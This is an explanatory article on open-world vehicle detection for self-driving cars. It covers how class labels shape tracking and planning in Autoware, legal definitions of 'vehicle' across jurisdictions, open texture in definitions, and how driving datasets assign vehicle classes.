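# Open-world vehicle detection: how self-driving cars handle a category that keeps changing

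## How does a self-driving car recognise a vehicle, and what can change?

Open-world vehicle detection is the problem of finding and identifying the vehicles around a self-driving car when some have a shape, size or purpose that was missing from the car's training data. Developers train the detection software, called the detector, on recordings in which people have marked each vehicle and named its class. Those recordings stay the same while manufacturers release new models, people tow and carry vehicles in unusual combinations, and legislatures change the rules about which machines may use which part of the road.

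When traffic differs from the training data, the car can miss an object, or detect it but give it the wrong class or size. It can also describe an object correctly but wrongly predict its movement or legal status. A fix for one of these failures may not help with another, so it is useful to understand the steps between sensing and steering.

### One van, from sensor to steering

Suppose the car is following a delivery van, seven metres long and two metres wide, down a city street. Most driving software handles this in stages. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, lists the stages as sensing, perception, planning and control. It splits the part of perception that deals with other road users into detection, tracking and prediction.

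Lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, gives the van's shape in three dimensions. Cameras capture details that shape doesn't show, such as the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Radar measures velocity and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, describes these roles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) and considers all three sensors indispensable. Tesla's robotaxis, however, rely on cameras alone (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026).

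The detector turns the sensor data into a list of objects. Its entry for the van contains a bounding box (position, size and heading), a class and a confidence score. The system discards any object that scores below the developers' minimum, so later stages receive no entry for a van that scores just under it.

Autoware, a widely used open-source driving platform, has no class for vans. Its classes are cars, trucks, buses, trailers, motorcycles, bicycles, pedestrians and unknown objects. It has to classify a van as a car or a truck, and the choice has significant consequences.

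A detection covers a single instant. The tracker joins detections across time, so that the van keeps one identity number, and estimates its velocity. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which extrapolates where the van should be next and then corrects that estimate with the new detection. Extrapolation needs a model of how the thing moves, and this is where the class label first matters. The Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker* page describes separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, passenger cars, large vehicles and unknown objects. (Trucks and buses are hard to tell from cars, so the tracker runs the car and large-vehicle models side by side.)

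The label also limits which detections may join a track. Under the default settings, a detection labelled "car" must cover between 3.6 and 12.1 square metres of ground. The van covers 14, so even a perfectly measured box fails if it is labelled "car", and the tracker cannot attach it to the van's existing track. The same box would pass if labelled "truck", for which the range is 6 to 36 square metres. The tracker also estimates a velocity for an unknown object, but by default it does not pass the estimate on.

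Prediction extends the track several seconds into the future. The Autoware Foundation's *map_based_prediction* page describes an earlier release of Autoware in which the rule for predicting an object's path depends on its label. The software predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow lanes, and assigns probabilities to staying in the current lane, changing to the left and changing to the right. It predicts a straight path for pedestrians and motorcycles, and adds a path across the crosswalk for pedestrians and bicycles near one. Stratil and colleagues report that learned predictors now dominate research, so these hand-written rules are not the state of the art, but they make the label's effect easy to see.

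The planner uses the predicted paths, the map and the car's own position to work out a trajectory. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides this job into choosing a path to the destination, choosing a manoeuvre and computing the exact motion. If the van now pulls over, the car steers around it only if its class is on a configurable list, according to the Autoware Foundation's *Avoidance module for static objects* page. The module checks whether an object is parked only if it is a car, truck, bus or trailer, using tests such as how long it has stood there and how close it is to a traffic light. In the example settings for cars, a parked vehicle gets at least 0.7 metres of clearance instead of 0.2, because a door may open. A separate module, the Autoware Foundation's *autoware obstacle cruise planner*, has an on/off switch for each class, including "unknown", that determines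 whether the car considers stopping for objects of that class.

The car has now used the detector's one-word label to choose a motion model, a size limit, a rule of movement and a safety margin. Stratil and colleagues warn that detection errors propagate through tracking and prediction, which happens through settings like these. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the uncertainties in the object list into existence (is there a road user at all?), classification (pedestrian or cyclist?) and state (how fast is it going?). The car can also make a wrong forecast from a list that is correct at that instant.

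Developers are moving away from this strict sequence. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how Tesla in 2024 replaced the whole chain, from camera input to steering and braking, with a single neural network. Such an end-to-end system may have no class label to inspect, which, as Stratil and colleagues observe, makes it harder to validate. The term "end-to-end" also covers other designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that the systems it surveys keep their internal structure and merely train it around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which learned representations flow between the parts of a large model, but the model also outputs explicit objects, partly so that safety checks can use them while the car drives.

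These systems still depend on past examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez are enthusiastic about end-to-end driving and think that large models cope better with novelty, but they concede that a model trained to imitate human drivers can struggle where there are few or no relevant examples. They look to a second round of training, much of it on simulated rare events, to fill the gap.

### What training on labelled examples does

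A training set for detection consists of images or lidar scans, each with a list of the objects in it. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) represents each object in an image with five numbers: a class label, two coordinates for the centre of the box around the object, and the box's width and height. A three-dimensional box needs a few more, including its heading. During training, the network proposes boxes, and an algorithm matches them with the boxes that annotators drew. A proposal that matches no annotated box counts as background. A loss function measures the proposals' errors in position, size and class, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The procedure repeats these steps over the whole set many times.

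If a street scene contains an e-scooter that nobody labelled, training counts a box around it as a mistake and pushes the network towards not drawing one. Joseph and colleagues stress that training explicitly teaches the detector to treat unlabelled objects as background, rather than just leaving it ignorant of them.

The detector also has no output for an object outside its known classes. A network trained on ten classes produces ten class scores and uses either an extra score or a threshold to identify background. This makes it a closed-set detector, one that can only output a class it was trained on or "background". As Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) explain in *FindMeIfYouCan*, when such a detector meets an unknown object, one whose class has no label in the training data, it either gives the object a known class with a score above the threshold or ignores it. Both errors are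 dangerous, but I think ignoring the object is worse, because a cargo tricycle labelled "car" is at least on the list of objects that the planner takes into account.

A bigger training set does not help by itself. COCO, for years a standard object detection dataset, has 1.5 million annotated objects according to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), but they all belong to just 80 categories.

### Scores, and where the car may drive

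To grade a detector, researchers usually count a detection as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) reaches a set threshold. IoU is the area or volume that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the detector draws a box of five metres by two inside the van's outline of seven metres by two, the boxes share 10 square metres and together cover 14, which gives an IoU of 0.71. At a threshold of 0.7 that counts as correct, although the box misses two metres of the van, which could be the two metres closest to the car behind.

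Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are right. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision (AP) combines the two measures into a score from 0 to 100. To calculate it for one class at a stated IoU threshold, researchers lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. Montoya and colleagues note that developers usually run a detector at whatever confidence threshold gives the best AP, averaged over the known classes. Recall counts only objects that are labelled in the test data, so if e-scooters are unlabelled, a detector can miss all of them and still have an excellent AP.

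A developer also has to state the car's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and traffic, in which the automated driving system is designed to operate. Waymo's ODD in Austin, Texas, began as a bounded area on the map, which the company enlarged as it collected more data, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. An ODD can exclude motorways or snow, but excluding unfamiliar vehicles is much harder because the developer doesn't control what other people drive on the streets it chooses.

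### Closed set, open set and open world

Closed-set detection assumes that the classes that appear in use are the same ones that appeared in training. Open-set detection drops that assumption, so the detector has to recognise the known classes and also mark objects that belong to none of them. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) still states the task this way.

In the open-world setting, the set of known classes grows over time. Joseph and colleagues credit the open-set idea to Scheirer and colleagues and the open-world idea to Bendale and colleagues, both of whom worked on classifying whole images. Joseph and colleagues define open-world detection as a cycle. At time *t*, the detector knows classes 1 to *C* and labels any object outside them 0. People then go through these unknowns, pick out *n* new classes that matter and label examples of them. The detector learns the new classes without retraining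 from scratch or losing the old ones. At time *t* + 1, the known classes run from 1 to *C* + *n*, and the cycle repeats.

This definition may be too simple for traffic. It allows the list of classes to grow, but each class stays fixed once learned, so "car" means the same at time *t* + 1 as at time *t*. On real roads, the contents of a class also change, and so do the rules that apply to it. For vehicles, an open world therefore has to mean a setting where objects of kinds absent from the training labels will appear and the kinds themselves change over time.

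### Five kinds of change

The mildest change is a new design within a known class, such as an electric delivery van with a smooth, blank front and small cameras instead of mirrors. The van is as big as other vans and drives like them, so any trouble arises in detection. Its unfamiliar look may lower the confidence score, and if the score falls below the threshold, the detector drops the van from the list. As long as the detector outputs a good box and the right class, the later stages work as before.

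A vehicle's size can change without changing its class. This can affect detection, and it can disrupt tracking even when the detector draws the box perfectly. For example, a pickup 6.2 metres long and 2.05 metres wide that is labelled as a car covers 12.7 square metres, which exceeds Autoware's default limit of 12.1 for a car. Size also matters for planning, because the avoidance module uses the object's outline to calculate how far to move sideways. If the box is 30 centimetres too narrow on the near side, the real clearance will be 30 centimetres less than planned.

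A new kind of vehicle disrupts detection first, and then every later stage. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) gives the example of e-scooters, which a detector trained on pedestrians and cars would fail to detect. The detector might pick up the rider and output "pedestrian", and the tracker would then apply a walking person's motion model to someone travelling at 25 kilometres an hour. Even a correct "unknown" label gives the planner too little information. Zhang and colleagues point out that a car has reason to wait for an unknown animal but to steer around unknown debris.

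Familiar objects can also appear in a new arrangement, such as a flatbed truck carrying a car that faces backwards. The training data may hold thousands of trucks and thousands of cars, and the detector may well find both, but the arrangement causes problems for tracking and prediction. To remove duplicates, Autoware's tracker deletes the younger of two tracks with known classes when they overlap by more than an IoU of 0.1. Seen from above, the car lies almost entirely within the truck's outline, so the overlap is well over that limit. If the car came into view first, the tracker deletes the truck. The remaining track shows a car that faces the traffic behind it while moving away from that traffic, so a prediction that relies on heading will have the car moving the wrong way.

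A vehicle's legal status can change without changing anything a sensor could detect. Suppose a city opens its crosswalks to light electric mopeds, which the detector has always correctly labelled as motorcycles. Detection and tracking still work, but Autoware's prediction rules add a path across the crosswalk only for pedestrians and bicycles, so a moped waiting at the kerb gets none. This error also affects the planner, because the Autoware Foundation's *autoware behavior velocity crosswalk module* chooses which road users to yield to by checking whether their predicted paths meet the area around the crosswalk. More pictures of mopeds would not fix this, because somebody has to notice that the law has changed and rewrite the rule.

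## Can "vehicle" be defined for a driving system?

Developers have to decide what counts as a vehicle before they can label one in a recording or write a rule for driving near one. Legislators have classified machines for as long as they have regulated traffic, but legal definitions disagree even about ordinary machines, and some depend on facts that no sensor can measure.

### Four machines and four legal texts

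The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty signed in Vienna that sets common traffic rules for its member countries, defines cycles, mopeds, motorcycles, trailers and motor vehicles, but not "vehicle". A cycle moves "solely by the muscular energy of the persons on that vehicle". A power-driven vehicle is "any self-propelled road vehicle", except those on rails and, in some countries, mopeds. A motor vehicle is a power-driven vehicle that people normally use to carry passengers or goods by road. This excludes farm tractors, which carry them only incidentally.

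US federal law uses the term "motor vehicle" to determine which machines have to meet the national safety standards. The statute, 49 U.S.C. 30102, defines it as a vehicle "driven or drawn by mechanical power" and "manufactured primarily for use on public streets, roads, and highways". A regulation, 49 CFR 571.3, divides motor vehicles into classes. For example, a motorcycle has a seat or saddle and at most three wheels on the ground, while a low-speed vehicle has four wheels and a top speed between 20 and 25 miles an hour.

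California's Vehicle Code defines "vehicle" much more broadly. Section 670 covers any device that can move or pull people or property "upon a highway", except devices that move only by human power or run only on rails (Justia, *CA Veh Code § 670*, 2025).

The European Union sorts vehicles into lettered categories. One regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) applies to motor vehicles in categories M and N, and their trailers (category O), "that are intended to be used on public roads". Article 4 describes category M as motor vehicles "designed and constructed primarily for the carriage of passengers and their luggage". Category N is for goods vehicles. A separate regulation covers category L, which contains mopeds, motorcycles, tricycles and light four-wheelers.

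Consider how these texts apply to a stand-up electric scooter, a two-wheeled cargo bike with a 250-watt motor that assists pedalling up to 25 kilometres an hour, a six-wheeled robot that delivers groceries along the pavement at walking pace, and a horse-drawn cart. Read literally, they give these answers:

| | E-scooter | Cargo bike with motor | Delivery robot | Horse-drawn cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
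| Vienna Convention | motorcycle | motorcycle | motor vehicle | vehicle, not power-driven |
| US federal "motor vehicle" | depends on the manufacturer | no | probably not | no |
| California "vehicle" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EU categories M, N, O and L | none | none | none | none |

The convention's odd classifications come from how it describes engines. A moped must have an internal combustion engine, so an electric scooter can't be a moped, but a motorcycle is any two-wheeled vehicle with "a propelling engine". If an electric motor counts as an engine, the scooter and the cargo bike are both motorcycles. The robot is a motor vehicle because it propels itself and carries goods by road, which the convention defines as the entire surface of a street, including the pavement. National laws can avoid these results only by adding their own definitions.

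Under the US statute, the cart is not a motor vehicle because a horse isn't mechanical power. The cargo bike is excluded because Congress declared in 2002 that low-speed electric bicycles are not motor vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, used similar reasoning in a letter about a bicycle whose small engine could not start it from a standstill. The rider's muscles were the main source of motion, so the bicycle did not run on "mechanical power". The scooter is harder to classify because, as NHTSA explains in another letter, a motor vehicle is one that the manufacturer expects to use public roads. Two nearly identical scooters could in principle be classified differently if one company built its scooter for city streets and the other for private campuses.

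All four machines fall outside the EU categories because the scooter has no seat, the cargo bike's motor is too weak, the robot is too slow and the cart has no engine. A self-driving car in a European city still has to avoid hitting them.

Officials who approve a new model can ask the manufacturer what it is for, but a driving system can't get that information from lidar. Legal classes also don't reliably match appearance. 49 CFR 571.3, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *571 3 definitions*, counts a wheelchair space in a vehicle that takes children to school as four seats, for classification only. Older EU rules, summarised in TransportPolicy.net's *EU: Vehicle Definitions*, treated certain four-wheeled vehicles with engines of up to 15 kilowatts as motor tricycles.

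The same machine can also count as a vehicle under one law but not another. The eCFR's *Definition of motor vehicle*, which comes from the US emissions rules, includes anything self-propelled that can carry people or "any material", but excludes machines that can't exceed 25 miles an hour. A four-wheeler with a top speed of 24 miles an hour is therefore a motor vehicle under the safety rules but not under the emissions rules. California's Vehicle Code excludes ordinary pedal bicycles, while *Cal. Pub. Resources Code § 42165* counts both bicycles and airplanes as vehicles. These definitions differ because the laws have different purposes, so a developer needs to consider a definition's purpose before copying it into a labelling manual.

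### How the law adds a class

When a new machine becomes common enough, legislators can give it a class of its own. Germany did this for e-scooters in June 2019 with an ordinance on small electric vehicles, the Elektrokleinstfahrzeuge-Verordnung. A machine in this class must have an electric motor, a design speed between 6 and 20 kilometres an hour, and a bar for steering or holding on. It may be at most 70 centimetres wide, 1.4 metres high and 2 metres long, and weigh at most 55 kilograms without its rider. Only a self-balancing machine may have a seat. Riders must use cycle lanes and cycle paths where these exist and the road where they don't, and may not ride on the pavement.

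The ordinance settled the status of most e-scooters, but electric unicycles and hoverboards, which have no bar, remained unclassified. It also changed where a self-driving car should predict scooters will ride, although they looked the same as before.

### Why no wording settles every case

A more careful definition would fix some of the odd answers in the table, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in his essay *Verifiability* (1945) that no definition can anticipate every case. Gold, for example, seems to have an exact definition. But if someone found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, the definition wouldn't settle whether it was gold, because nobody who wrote it had thought of that case. Waismann called this property open texture and distinguished it from vagueness, which affects words such as "heap" whose everyday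 use already wavers. A more precise rule can remove vagueness, but open texture remains because even a precise rule covers only the possibilities that people foresaw when they wrote it.

The best-known example, given by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in 1958, is a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the park. The rule clearly applies to a car, but it's unclear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and that whoever applies the rule to a debatable case has to make a decision that the word's meaning doesn't settle. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on what the rule is for. If veterans want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck is undoubtedly a vehicle, but it's far from clear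 that the rule was meant to keep it out.

Fuller's point applies well to driving. A self-driving car should avoid hitting the memorial truck as it would any other obstacle, but classifying it as a truck would give the wrong prediction about whether it will pull out into traffic.

Courts have to decide borderline cases of "vehicle" when someone's case depends on it. In a 1977 California ruling, excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, the court said that a motor vehicle doesn't stop being one each time the driver turns off the ignition, because what counts is whether it can move under its own power. The law firm Greg Hill & Associates describes a more recent California appeal by a man with a seven-year prison sentence. He argued that the machine in his case was not a "vehicle" under section 670 because it was slow, designed for moving storage bins and not normally driven on a highway.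 The definition's current wording was decades old by then, but it was still open to this argument.

Developers may not be able to rely on a dictionary or usage data to find out what ordinary people count as a vehicle. For *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked ordinary people, law students and US judges whether various objects fell under a term, including "vehicle" with examples like Hart's. Some participants judged by their own understanding of the word, some by a dictionary definition, and others by data on how people commonly use it in texts. Participants included more objects when they used the dictionary definition, and leaned towards the most typical cases, such as cars, when they used the usage data. Neither method reliably matched the judgments of people who simply applied the word.

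Tobia's results show that it is a mistake to assume a word's meaning excludes any use missing from a large collection of texts. He calls this the "Nonappearance Fallacy". People readily apply words to things that never appear in such a collection. Driving recordings have the same limitation. If no three-wheeled delivery pod appears in a million labelled frames, that shows only that the recording cars encountered none, or that the annotators had no label for it.

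### What to detect, and how well

Engineers write requirements, which are supposed to be more exact than ordinary speech. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes a way of organising perception requirements. It starts from a triangle whose corners are a concept, the real situations it applies to, and the sensor data they produce. A concept gets its meaning from its link to real situations. Perception has to work backwards, from a situation through the sensor data to the concept.

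A concept specification describes what the car has to perceive. For a pedestrian, it gives a definition and lists the attributes that matter for driving, such as position, extent, movement and activity. It should also list conditions that may affect perception, such as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden. A performance specification sets how well the car has to perceive these things, including the distance at which it must detect them, the allowed uncertainty and the time limit. These requirements can differ between driving scenarios, and engineers derive them by working out which mistakes could lead to a crash.

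For a cargo tricycle with a large box at the front, the performance specification might require the car to detect it from 80 metres away within half a second. The concept specification has to define whether the box is part of the tricycle. If it doesn't, annotators may draw the outline only as far as the rider's handlebars, and a detector that reproduces this outline will pass every performance test while leaving out a metre of the tricycle.

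One definition can rely on others. For example, Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as "a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider". Whether someone on an e-scooter is a pedestrian therefore depends on what counts as riding and, if the machine has a cabin, on whether it counts as a vehicle.

Czarnecki and Salay use the term "conceptual uncertainty" for the problem that arises when people can reasonably interpret a definition in different ways. It leaves developers unsure which situations to record as examples, and it leads annotators to label the same object differently. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring it through expert reviews or statistics on how often annotators disagree. If six annotators in ten call the tricycle a bicycle and four call it a motorcycle, asking another hundred will give a better estimate of the split but won't show who is right. The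 statistic also misses objects that never appear in the recordings, because annotators can't disagree about them. Czarnecki and Salay make the more general point that only extensive testing and data collection in the field will reveal situations that nobody thought to specify. Their position paper doesn't measure how much any of these factors affects a detector.

### When the training data serve as the definition

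When a concept is not fully specified, training data often fill the gap. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020), developers want perception software to detect all the elements that affect driving decisions, and only those. Nobody knows how to write this requirement mathematically, though engineers can usually do so for the software that steers and brakes. The training data therefore become what the paper calls "an implicit specification" of what to detect.

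Some safety researchers also argue that developers can fully specify perception only by defining a training set, according to Hoss and colleagues. This is a problem for ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in electronic systems, which assumes that developers have specified everything the system does. It also means that no test of perception can be complete, because testers have no full specification to check the results against.

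If the data are the specification, then a missing label is an error in the specification, and a detector that ignores unlabelled e-scooters still meets that specification. Test data with the same gap can't expose the error. Finding it requires information from outside the dataset, such as a traffic law, a crash report or a written statement of what the car must be able to avoid.

Marko and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete list of relevant objects. Developers usually name a few, such as cars, bikes, pedestrians and wheelchairs, but have no clear way to tell when the list is complete. They can know in advance that an object is relevant if it appears in the safety requirements, if it's common, or if experts think of it. But an object that people find unimportant can still matter a great deal to an automated car. Marko and colleagues call any division of the world into relevant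 and irrelevant parts "inherently wrong", because anything physically possible can happen on a road. They accept that developers have to make the division anyway, since a specification has to end somewhere. They also expect it to go out of date because of changes such as the arrival of e-scooters, faster bicycles and new traffic laws.

Practitioners report similar difficulties. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants included product owners, system architects, machine learning engineers and a safety engineer. About 90 per cent of them discussed how to turn requirements for the whole system into requirements for its parts, and several said the traditional methods are hard to apply.

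One participant said it was hard to know "what the future expects and what type of classes we want", so their team specifies many classes as a precaution. This seems sensible, because software can quickly merge two narrow classes, but people have to go back through old recordings to split a broad one. But it can't help with a machine that didn't exist when the team wrote its list.

Even labels that seem simple can cause trouble. Another participant's annotators mark whether a vehicle is in the recording car's lane, but it is unclear which lane that is when the car is changing lanes. The participant said such cases cause a lot of confusion among annotators. A third participant asked how anyone could tell whether the data covered enough variety of children, not just enough children. These are all problems with the concept specification.

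Performance specifications are no easier to write. One interviewee wondered whether 100 per cent recall would be good enough if precision was only 50 per cent. Another could work out roughly how accurate the car's functions needed to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes, because that depended on software other people were writing. Some clients asked the annotation company for more accuracy than anyone could have achieved with the recordings they sent.

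Habibullah and colleagues interviewed nineteen people, recruited through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts, so their study can't show how common these problems are. They found few new themes after the fifth interview, which suggests that the participants broadly agreed about where the difficulties lie. The interviews are also more than four years old, and annotation tools have changed since then, though the problem of choosing classes for machines that nobody has seen yet is less likely to have gone away.

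### Deriving classes from duties

If "vehicle" is so hard to define, a developer could start from what the car has to do. Traffic law imposes different duties towards different objects. For instance, a driver may have to give way to a pedestrian but not to a wild animal. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) use these differences to decide which classes a car needs to distinguish. They take the German road traffic code (StVO) as their example and assume the self-driving vehicle is an ordinary car.

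The first step is to extract from the traffic code every requirement that applies to the car, together with its conditions. For example, one rule requires vehicles to let pedestrians cross the carriageway at a pedestrian crossing. The car must perceive the carriageway to obey this rule, even though it doesn't have to do anything to it. The result is a list of object categories, each with its own set of requirements.

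Mori and colleagues next deal with overlapping categories. A bus is a vehicle, so every requirement about vehicles also applies to buses. They use WordNet, a database of words and the relations between them, to pass requirements down from general categories to specific ones. They then merge any categories that end up with exactly the same requirements, because the car doesn't need to tell them apart to follow the law.

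They then arrange the classes in a tree. The root is the empty set, for objects that the law doesn't mention. Every other class has all the requirements of the class above it and some more. If a class could go in several places, they choose one using the penalties in Germany's catalogue of traffic fines.

A made-up legal code might give a car three duties towards an object: avoid hitting it (*a*), leave extra room when overtaking it (*o*), and let it cross at a crossing (*c*). A tree and a wall both have the set {*a*}, so they form one class. A cyclist has {*a*, *o*} and a pedestrian has {*a*, *o*, *c*}. The cyclist's class goes below the class for trees and walls, and the pedestrian's goes below the cyclist's, because each adds a duty to the class above it. This nesting gives the car a safe fallback when it can't tell whether a distant figure is a cyclist or a pedestrian, since treating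 the figure as a pedestrian fulfils both sets of duties.

The law rarely specifies which collisions would be worse, so Mori and colleagues add a second layer for safety. It separates vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and motorcyclists, from people inside vehicles. It also separates obstacles that could injure the car's passengers from those that would only cause damage, based on size and rigidity, and singles out objects that may move erratically, such as animals and children. A third layer divides the classes by appearance, so that annotators don't have to put trees and walls under one label. It uses names from the legal text and classes from well-known driving datasets.

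The legal step produces 39 classes on seven levels, and about half of them are things the car can't collide with, such as locations. The safety step adds only 6, because the legal duties already capture many of the differences between vulnerable road users and other traffic. That makes 45, but the paper's discussion gives 49. The appearance step has 55 classes from the legal text, 5 from detection datasets and 20 from datasets that label every pixel of an image. That makes 80, but the discussion gives 100. Mori and colleagues don't explain either difference. The itemised figures are safer to cite, and the paper's main argument works with either set.

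Mori and colleagues conclude that existing driving datasets don't sufficiently consider the legal and safety side of driving. In their survey, the largest number of classes in a dataset for object detection was 23, in nuScenes, and the largest for pixel-by-pixel labelling was 66, in Mapillary Vistas. These counts alone are weak evidence for the conclusion, because about half of the 39 legal classes have nothing to do with collisions, and some are places, which can't sensibly be boxed, so a detection dataset wouldn't be expected to include them. The way the classes were chosen is better evidence. Dataset designers have tended to choose classes for frequency, variety and visual similarity, and those criteria don't ensure that two objects with different legal duties get different labels.

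Mori and colleagues also looked for safe fallbacks in the real code and found very few. Only four legal classes have exactly one other legal class below them, as in the cyclist and pedestrian example. They rejected two of those because a mistake about a motorway or a built-up area would make the car badly misjudge the speed limit. Most confusions between legal classes would directly cause the car to break a traffic rule. This suggests that a car often can't simply assume the most demanding class when it's unsure.

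The method has other gaps. Mori and colleagues chose the German code arbitrarily and don't know how similar the classes from another country's law would be. They leave out the different types of traffic signs and markings, although one dataset they cite has 313 classes of sign. They also leave out changeable properties, such as the colour of a traffic light, and relations between objects, such as a police officer overruling a signal. Nobody has yet tested whether a car with these classes drives better, and Mori and colleagues say their results need such validation.

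### Does open texture disappear?

Mori and colleagues think legal classes have an important advantage because they apply to any object the car encounters, including rare ones that detectors usually group together as unfamiliar. On this view, a developer facing a new machine needs to know only which duties the car has towards it, not whether it's really a vehicle.

But the duties are written in ordinary words, so the method moves the open texture from "vehicle" to the nouns in the traffic code. If a delivery robot is waiting at a pedestrian crossing, someone has to decide whether it counts as a pedestrian to know whether the car must let it cross. This is Hart's question with "pedestrian" in place of "vehicle", and WordNet can't answer it for a machine that has no entry. The safety layer has the same problem, since Mori and colleagues say that placing objects in it takes human expert knowledge.

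Shifting the question to duties still helps, because legislators and courts can answer questions about duties and a developer can track their answers. In 2020, Germany added a rule that drivers of motor vehicles in towns must leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking pedestrians, cyclists or riders of small electric vehicles. Mistaking an e-scooter for a bicycle doesn't affect this duty, but a car that mistakes one for a moped may pass too close. The English translation of the code that Mori and colleagues cite dates from 2018, before the rule or the legal class of small electric vehicles existed, so anyone who uses their method has to repeat it whenever the law changes.

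Knowing its duties towards an object also isn't enough for the car to predict what the object will do next. A bicycle and an e-scooter may need the same overtaking distance but brake and turn differently, and a predictor that treats them alike could misjudge both. Mori and colleagues cover a little of this with a class for erratic movement, but their classes leave out speed.

The duty to avoid collisions is the least affected by open texture. It covers any object that could cause harm, though that phrase is also debatable, since a cardboard box may be empty or full of bricks. Still, sensors can measure an object's size, position and speed, and a car can use these to keep clear of the object even if its legal class is unsettled.

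## What do the datasets that train detectors count as a vehicle?

Driving datasets have different rules for labeling vehicles. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) uses the label "car" for cars, SUVs and vans, including the delivery van from the first section. *ROAD* (2021) sorts most larger vehicles by size and labels the same van a "medium vehicle". *SemanticKITTI* (2019) counts a van as a truck if its body is separate from the driver's cabin. These rules are all valid, but detectors trained on different datasets will give the van different labels. As the Autoware settings showed, the label then affects how the car tracks the van and plans around it.

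### From four classes to 66

The number of classes ranges from four for Waymo's lidar boxes to 66 in Mapillary Vistas, by Mori and colleagues' count. A single dataset can use several class lists.

KITTI, from 2012, is the oldest of the well-known datasets. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first large driving dataset to combine several sensors with three-dimensional object labels. Its classes include "Tram" and "Misc". *Step 4*, an annotation tutorial from the software company Voxel51, describes "Misc" as a catch-all for edge cases.

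nuScenes, released in full in 2019, contains 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore and has 23 classes. Ten of them are vehicles, according to the documentation of py123d, a tool that converts driving datasets to a common format. They are cars, trucks, articulated ("bendy") buses, rigid buses, construction vehicles, ambulances, police vehicles, trailers, bicycles and motorcycles. "Personal mobility", the natural class for an e-scooter and its rider, comes under pedestrians.

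Most published nuScenes scores are based on a shorter list of classes. For the detection task, *nuScenes* (2020) merges similar classes and removes those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which leaves ten. It combines the two kinds of bus and drops the classes for ambulances, police vehicles and personal mobility. The threshold can't be the only reason for the removals, because it also drops the class for things that people push or pull, which has 24,605 annotations according to the *data card nuScenes*.

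The Waymo Open Dataset has one broad "vehicle" class for its boxes. Its other lidar boxes are for pedestrians, cyclists and signs, according to Waymo's *Perception* page. But the dataset also has segmentation labels, which give a class to each lidar point or camera pixel. The lidar points have 23 classes, including car, truck, bus and "other vehicle", and the camera pixels have 28, including "trailer" and "other large vehicle". When Waymo (2022) added the lidar labels, it said that boxes alone can leave out important information.

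A detector trained on Waymo's boxes therefore can't tell a bus from a hatchback, even though the same dataset contains labels that separate them. Waymo's robotaxis don't necessarily have this limitation. According to Waymo's *About* page, the public dataset is only a fraction of the company's training data and doesn't reflect its systems' full capabilities.

### Trailers, trams and people on machines

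Datasets have different written rules for trailers. nuScenes gives them their own class. In *SemanticKITTI*, which adds point-by-point labels to KITTI's recordings, a trailer attached to a truck is part of the truck, while other trailers are "other-vehicle". Unhooking a trailer from a truck therefore changes its class, even though its shape stays the same. *InfraParis* (2023) counts a caravan as a "car" but excludes other types of trailer from that class. The same caravan is an "other-vehicle" in SemanticKITTI.

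Standards writers have also had trouble deciding what counts as a vehicle. ASAM, a standards body, publishes formats for describing traffic in driving simulations. Its *Enumeration VehicleCategory* includes trailers, trams, trains and stand-up scooters. In ASAM's *Review feedback*, a reviewer asks whether a trailer is "really a vehicle by itself". One could reasonably say it isn't, since it can't move under its own power.

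Trams have their own class in KITTI and share an "on rails" class with trains in InfraParis. SemanticKITTI groups them with caravans under "other-vehicle". Trams don't appear in the class lists of nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset.

Designers also have to decide where a machine ends and its rider begins. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), which covers Indian traffic, puts a two-wheeler and its rider in one box. SemanticKITTI separates an empty bicycle from a "bicyclist", but tells annotators to use "bicyclist" even when a person is only standing next to the bicycle. A detector trained on these labels may therefore report a cyclist when someone is unlocking a bike, and a predictor could expect that person to ride off at any moment. (They might, of course.)

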